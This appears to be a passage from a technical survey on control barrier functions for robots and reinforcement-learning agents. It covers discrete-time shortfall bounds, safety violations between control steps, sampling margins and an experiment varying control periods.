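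Both filters searched for a safe action by trying actions in a simulator. One predicted h 0.01 seconds ahead, which is the full control period. The other predicted it 0.00001 seconds ahead, which is practically the continuous condition, but the robot still held the chosen action for 0.01 seconds. With the full-period prediction, h rose steadily until it was above zero. With the shorter prediction, h suddenly dropped far below zero between steps 50 and 60.

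Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the terms of order Δt² and higher in the change of h, which the continuous condition leaves out. A prediction over a thousandth of the period captures only the initial slope of h, and a turn that raises h at first can lower it if the turn lasts too long. As the robot turns, e grows until the heading is at right angles to the direction of the obstacle, then shrinks.

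Only the prediction time differed, so the comparison isolates its effect. However, the longer prediction used the same Euler equations as the simulation, so the discrete filter predicted the result of each action exactly and could hardly fail as long as a suitable action existed. The robot also started outside the safe set, so the experiment tests recovery from an unsafe state rather than the ability to stay in a safe one.

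### How far h can fall below zero

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for a robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so that the next position is q + Δt v. Control theorists call this system a *single integrator*. A first-order expansion of h gives

h(q + Δt v) = h(q) + Δt ∇h(q)ᵀv + R,

where R is the error from treating h as a straight slope over the step. The filter ensures that ∇h(q)ᵀv ≥ −α h(q). Substituting this and assuming the worst sign for R leads to

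h(qₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(qₖ) − |R|.

This is the discrete-time barrier condition with η = αΔt, except for the error |R|. Let μ(Δt) be the largest value of |R| in the region where the robot moves. The error then acts like a slack of μ(Δt) at every step. As with slack, the losses accumulate to at most μ(Δt)/η, so if αΔt is above zero and no greater than 1,

h(qₖ) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q₀) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The last term is the shortfall. If the gradient of h is continuous, μ(Δt) shrinks faster than Δt, so the shortfall goes to zero as the control period does.

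For example, in the circular arena, where h = 1 − ‖q‖², the error R is exactly −‖v‖²Δt². At a speed of 1 metre per second, μ(Δt) is Δt² and the shortfall is Δt/α. The table uses α = 1 per second.

| Time for which each action is held | Shortfall in h at 1 m/s | Distance outside the arena at 1 m/s | Distance outside the arena at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.005 | 2.5 mm | 10 mm |
| 20 ms | 0.02 | 10 mm | 39 mm |
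| 50 ms | 0.05 | 25 mm | 95 mm |

The robot can get this far out if it keeps circling along the edge at 1 metre a second with 20-millisecond periods. The value of h is −0.0004 after one step and −0.013 after a second, and it approaches −0.02, where the filter's inward correction exactly cancels the outward error of each step. A designer who knows the shortfall can subtract it from h in advance, so that the robot stays inside the real arena at every control step.

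A larger α reduces the shortfall because the filter corrects more strongly once h is negative. With a 20-millisecond time step, α can be at most 50, and that value lowers the shortfall to 0.0004. But it also lets the robot approach the edge much faster, so a robot that needs time to brake may not stop in time.

Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous-time tools apply directly to training simulations if Δt is small enough, typically 0.01 seconds or less. They derive this figure from the stability and computing time of the physics engine, neither of which depends on the barrier. In the arena, the shortfall also grows with the square of the speed. At 5 metres a second, a period of 0.01 seconds allows a shortfall of 0.25, and the robot could end up 12 centimetres outside.

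### Errors that a faster rate does not remove

The theorem assumes that h has a continuous gradient, but in the navigation experiment of Yang and colleagues, h is the smallest of the distances to all obstacles and walls. Its gradient jumps wherever the nearest two are equally close. At such a point the error R shrinks only in proportion to Δt, so the shortfall does not go to zero.

A filter that slows only the approach to the nearer wall can let an agent run into a corner. Suppose the agent is half a metre from both walls, α is 1 per second, and the policy keeps proposing 1 metre per second towards each. The agent moves at full speed towards the wall that is farther away until that wall becomes the nearer one. The filter then slows the approach to that wall instead, and it keeps switching between the two. On average, the agent approaches each wall at more than half the proposed speed. It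 reaches them after about 0.8 seconds, still moving towards each at an average of half a metre per second. Running the filter more often makes it switch faster but hardly changes the result.

The theorem does not explain why the filtered agents stayed safe in training. Perhaps they rarely drove into corners. Away from these switching points, the theorem is more pessimistic than necessary. The distance to a round obstacle is convex and the distance to a flat wall is linear, so the error R in this experiment is either helpful or zero.

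The assumption of a single integrator matters more for real machines. If a robot moves towards an obstacle faster than its command by an amount e, it loses an extra eΔt of distance in each control period. Dividing by αΔt, as in the bound, gives an additional shortfall of

e/α,

which does not depend on Δt. If h is a distance, an error of 0.1 metres a second and α = 1 per second allow the robot to end up 10 centimetres too close at any control rate. The same problem affects the navigation runs in which Yang and colleagues added random noise to the agent's velocity, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed. The theorem does not cover those runs.

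The proof also assumes that the robot never leaves a closed and bounded region, since otherwise μ(Δt) could be infinite. In the arena one can prove this, because a robot with limited speed never gets beyond the shortfall. For other systems, the assumption is itself a kind of safety claim that someone has to establish first. The proof also assumes that the executed velocity is a fixed, smooth function of position, whereas a learning agent draws its actions at random from a policy that keeps changing. This problem is easier to fix, because the derivation only requires each executed velocity to meet the condition, so it still works if μ(Δt) covers every velocity up to a known top speed.

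The humanoid experiments fall outside the theorem mainly because the simulated robot has legs, joints and mass, so its body cannot change velocity instantly. The barriers are convex or linear, so their curvature is not a problem. The filter's reliability depends on how closely the body and foot follow the simplified motion, but Yang and colleagues do not report how large the tracking error is.

In the bound, Δt is the time the robot holds a filtered command. Yang and colleagues give 0.005 seconds for the humanoid, which is the physics step, but the policy runs at 50 Hz. If the filter runs once per policy decision, the robot holds each command for 0.02 seconds, twice their guideline of 0.01 seconds. In the arena example, using 0.005 seconds instead would understate the shortfall by a factor of four.

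## Does safety at the control steps imply safety between them?

No, the discrete-time barrier condition ensures safety only at the control steps. A machine can leave the safe set and return before the next step, like the robot arm that hit a post between two safe samples. This can happen even if the next-state map F is exact.

### A path that cuts through a keep-out zone

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line at 2 metres a second past a circular keep-out zone with a radius of 0.25 metres, and h is its distance from the edge of the zone. At 20 Hz, it travels 0.1 metres between samples. If two successive samples lie on the edge, h is zero at both, so the discrete-time condition holds for every η. But the path between them is a chord whose midpoint is √(0.25² − 0.05²) = 0.245 metres from the centre, so the robot cuts about 0.005 metres into the zone.

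Suppose a robot moves in a straight line at 2 m/s, and two consecutive sampled positions lie on the boundary of a circular keep-out zone with a radius of 0.25 metres. At 5 Hz, the robot travels 0.4 metres between samples, so the midpoint of its path is √(0.25² − 0.2²) = 0.15 metres from the centre. The robot goes 0.10 metres into the zone and stays inside it between the two samples, but a log of the sampled states shows no violation. For short steps, the depth is close to (vΔt)²/(8R), where v is the speed, Δt the control period and R the radius, so doubling the control rate reduces the depth to about a quarter.

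A cautious η does not prevent this. If both samples are 5 centimetres outside the zone, h has not fallen, so the condition holds even for η = 0. At 5 Hz, the path between them still goes 2.6 centimetres into the zone.

Whether safety at the control steps implies safety between them depends on the shape of the safe set. A straight line between two points of a round arena stays inside the arena, so a robot that moves in straight lines and is safe at the control steps is also safe between them. When the robot must instead stay outside a round obstacle, a straight line between two safe points can cross the obstacle. The continuous-time condition let a robot drift out of a round arena, but it stops a robot at the obstacle's edge from starting along such a line, because it forbids any velocity that points into the obstacle.

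Machines with momentum can leave even a convex safe set between control steps and return by the next one. For example, a real pendulum with the mass, length and torque limit of the task used by Cheng and colleagues, controlled every 0.05 seconds, could cross the 1-radian limit at one step at 0.8 radians a second, reverse under full torque and be back at 1 radian by the next step. It would reach about 1.01 radians between the two steps.

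### When a simulator misses the violation

In several of the training studies, the physics step is as long as the control period, so the simulator computes no states between control steps. If the robot crosses a keep-out zone between two control steps, no check of the simulated states can detect it. A simulator with shorter physics steps computes states between control steps, but the experiment still misses the violation if its safety check reads only the states at the control steps.

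Checking safety at every physics step removes most of the problem. With physics steps of 10 milliseconds, the robot moves 2 centimetres between checks and could cut at most 0.2 millimetres into the unsafe region without being detected.

### A margin proportional to the control period

The usual repair is to demand more than h ≥ 0 at the control steps, so that h has no time to fall below zero between them. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin δ to the discrete-time condition:

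h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ) + δ, with δ ≥ G M Δt.

Here G is the steepest slope of h, and M is the state's maximum rate of change. By the theorem, if h(s₀) ≥ 0, some action always meets this condition, and the filter chooses such an action at each step, then h stays at or above zero at every instant.

The proof works backwards from the end of the control period. Since h(sₖ) is not negative, the condition makes h(sₖ₊₁) at least δ. While the machine holds its action, h can change by at most GM per second, so it changes by at most GMΔt over the period. Therefore h cannot have been below zero at any earlier moment in the period, and the same argument applies to the next period.

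The margin is 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 metres if h is a distance with a slope of 1, the robot moves at up to 1 metre a second, and the control period is 50 milliseconds.

The margin covers the time between samples but not errors in the predicted next state, so Tan and colleagues add another term for those errors. This term shrinks with Δt⁵ when the prediction uses a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard and accurate way to integrate equations of motion.

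The theorem's condition is very demanding near the edge. At h = 0, it requires h to rise by GMΔt in one step, the most it can rise, so a robot still moving towards the obstacle cannot meet it. If the robot keeps meeting the condition, the same algebra as for slack, with the sign reversed, shows that h moves up towards at least δ/η. With δ = 0.05 metres and η = 0.1, the robot ends up at least half a metre from the obstacle. A higher control rate hardly helps if the designer converts η to keep the same decay per second, because δ and η then shrink together.

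In one of their simulations, Tan and colleagues use η = 1 and δ = 0.01 for a vehicle that starts at 2 metres a second, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. The vehicle stayed safe, but the theorem would require δ to be at least 0.2 based on the initial speed alone. The run therefore illustrates the filter but doesn't test the theorem's margin.

A designer can waste less space by applying the ordinary discrete-time condition to h − δ, which gives

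h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ) + ηδ.

The robot must then start with h ≥ δ, and h stays at or above δ at every control step. The backward argument still covers the time between steps, but the robot has to keep only 0.05 metres away instead of 0.5. Even 0.025 metres is enough, because every moment in a control period lies within Δt/2 of a control step.

Even the smaller margin can be much larger than necessary. For the robot passing the keep-out zone at 2 metres a second, the table compares the full margin GMΔt with the clearance that a straight path needs.

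| Control rate | Deepest cut with both samples on the edge | Clearance needed at the samples | Margin GMΔt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 0.08 cm | 0.08 cm | 4 cm |
| 20 Hz | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 Hz | 2.1 cm | 1.9 cm | 20 cm |
| 5 Hz | 10 cm | 7.0 cm | 40 cm |

The margin is so large because it allows for a robot that drives straight at the obstacle and straight back within one control period, which a robot holding a constant velocity cannot do.

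### Smaller margins from the curvature of h

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, had already found a way to use this fact. With the sign changed so that h ≥ 0 means safe, their condition at each control step is

dh/dt ≥ −(η/Δt) h(sₖ) + cΔt/2.

The number c is the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall during the coming period, or zero if it cannot fall. At a time τ after the control step, h is at least

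(1 − ητ/Δt) h(sₖ) + cτ(Δt − τ)/2.

Neither term can be negative for τ between 0 and Δt, so the machine is safe throughout the period. For control-affine dynamics, the condition is linear in the action, so a quadratic program can enforce it.

In the keep-out example, the distance to a round zone is convex along a straight path, so c is zero and the robot needs no margin. In a round arena with a radius of 1 metre, a robot moving at 1 metre a second near the edge has a c of about 1. Over 50 milliseconds, the correction to h is cΔt²/2, or roughly a millimetre, compared with 50 millimetres from GMΔt.

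Breeden and colleagues prove that the margin they add to the barrier condition is at most half as large as the margin in a comparable method based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. In simulations, a wheeled robot and a rotating spacecraft completed tasks that were infeasible under an older method.

The condition works only if the action affects dh/dt directly, which rules out a distance barrier for a vehicle controlled through its acceleration. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the idea to such barriers. For a barrier that the action does affect directly, with the usual linear decay, the paper's condition is the one above with η = 1 − e^(−αΔt), but slightly stricter because its c limits changes in dh/dt in both directions, including those that would help.

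In a simulation, a robot had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre and reach a target behind it within 5 seconds, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. The ordinary continuous-time filter let the robot cross the obstacle's boundary when it started facing the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side. The filter with the margin ran out of permitted actions from those same headings, and also from 30 and 90 degrees, where the deadline for reaching the target was too strict.

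A relaxed version of the filter reached the target safely from every heading tested. When no action meets the full condition, it raises η towards 1 but keeps the margin, so h may fall faster but not below zero. This is safer than ordinary slack, though it doesn't help if no action meets the condition even at η = 1.

### What a margin costs a learning agent

A margin shrinks the region the agent may explore. With the full 10-centimetre margin at 20 Hz, the keep-out zone grows from a radius of 0.25 to 0.35 metres, and its area almost doubles. At 5 Hz, its area grows almost sevenfold. A 60-centimetre gap between two such zones narrows to 40 centimetres at 20 Hz and closes at 5 Hz. If the fastest route runs through that gap, an agent trained at 5 Hz can never discover it.

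Margins can also block the actions an agent needs to get away from an obstacle. Liu and colleagues' unrelaxed filter permitted no action in situations where a safe path existed. In such situations during training, a filter with slack would give up part of the margin and lose the guarantee of safety between steps.

The bounds may be hard to obtain. G is known if the designer wrote down h, and M may follow from the machine's top speed. But c depends on how the forces on the machine change with its state, which an agent with an incomplete model may still be learning. The Gaussian process from the earlier sections does not provide c, because one-step residuals contain no information about the path between samples. If the designer guesses a bound too low, the guarantee fails, while too high a guess unnecessarily reduces the space the agent can use.

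*Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* uses a margin that covers both model errors and the time between samples. The guarantee holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chance of failure. However, the margin requires known Lipschitz constants and an extra constraint on the action.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to set a margin for errors in predicting what people will do. Its separate margin for the time between samples still comes from Lipschitz constants and grows in proportion to Δt.

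A designer can also accept small violations and rely on fast control, which control theorists call *practical safety*. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) proves that for any tolerated shortfall d, a small enough sampling error keeps h above −d. This proof and the bound in the previous section both assume a smooth controller, so neither applies to an agent that explores at random.

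### Do training studies use such margins?

No study of barrier filters in training appears to have used a margin for the time the machine holds each action. The closest is Rabiee and Safari's margin, which covers only the gaps in a predicted escape path.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses the question in a remark. Its method first trains a backup policy that brings the machine quickly to a small set of states known to be safe. It then trains the task policy behind a filter that ensures the backup policy can still reach that set. The method achieved 100 per cent safety on a simulated lane-keeping task and on a quadrotor with ten state variables.

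Yun and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the sampled dynamics. Between samples, they rely on smooth dynamics and a "sufficiently fast control rate", but they don't give a rate. A designer could derive one from the margin conditions above. For example, if the designer can spare 2 centimetres around each obstacle and the robot moves at up to 1 metre a second, the full margin GMΔt allows a control period of at most 20 milliseconds.

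### An experiment with different control periods

In a September 2026 experiment, Feng, Sahin and colleagues trained safety controllers with different control periods (*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*). For each period, they trained one neural network to rate states and another to choose actions. Their method comes from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a controller can still avoid failure, or reach a goal safely.

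Experiments on a simulated car and a two-link robot arm used a short, fixed physics step, so that only the control period (the time between decisions) varied. At every control period tested except 0.5 seconds, the policies kept the system safe when it started from nearly any state where this was possible.

In a harder task with ten state variables, two cars had to pass each other on a narrow road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle and reach their goals within 8 seconds. The paper explicitly states the fixed physics step only for the two smaller systems. The table gives the results for 20,000 starting states.

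| Control period | Successful runs | Starting states rated safe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 82.01% | All | 1.9 h |
| 0.050 s | 99.71% | All | 1.1 h |
| 0.075 s | 93.49% | All | 0.9 h |
| 0.100 s | 96.31% | All | 0.8 h |
| 0.125 s | 99.99% | All | 0.7 h |
| 0.150 s | 99.98% | All | 0.6 h |
| 0.300 s | 78.75% | None | 0.6 h |

(The third column follows from the paper's error rates. Its false positive rate of 100 per cent in the first six rows sounds alarming, but it means only that the network rated every start as safe, including the ones from which the policy failed.)

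The shortest control period gave almost the worst result. Feng and colleagues explain that a shorter period divides the 8 seconds into more decisions (320 at 0.025 seconds, compared with 64 at 0.125), so learning errors build up over more steps, and that different actions lead to next states that are harder to tell apart. They attribute the poor result at 0.3 seconds to too coarse an approximation of the dynamics. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs for this table, so the dip at 0.075 seconds may be chance.

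The experiment suggests that a faster control rate does not necessarily make a filter with a learned barrier safer. Shortening the control period makes violations between steps shallower when the model is exact, but it may also make a learned barrier less accurate. A designer who changes the rate should therefore retrain and retest the barrier. The last row shows that slow rates can also be a problem, since a filter based on that network would treat every start as unsafe, although the policy succeeded from most of them.

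The table cannot show how often violations occurred between decisions, because it does not separate collisions from late arrivals. Each row also uses newly trained networks, so the effect of holding actions longer is mixed with that of different training. The physics step matters too. Each car has a top speed of 7 metres a second, and their centres must stay at least 2 metres apart. If the test had checked only the states at the decisions, two cars meeting at top speed could have come 0.2 metres too close unnoticed at a control period of 0.125 seconds, and could have driven straight through each other at 0.3 seconds.

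The runs in the table also had no barrier filter. The paper tests a discrete-time barrier filter on a race car, but doesn't vary the control period. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car had no collisions, while the same controller without a filter collided in about half. A small physical car then completed ten laps without a collision at up to 1.5 metres a second.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur between steps and propose simulating each transition at a finer resolution. Their method then rates an action by the lowest safety value during the transition, rather than by the value at the end. A filter that already predicts the next state with a simulator could do the same with little extra computation, because the simulator computes the intermediate states anyway. If the filter checked every 2-millisecond physics step, the robot passing the keep-out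 zone would need a margin of 2 millimetres, compared with 5 centimetres if it checked only the control steps at 20 Hz.
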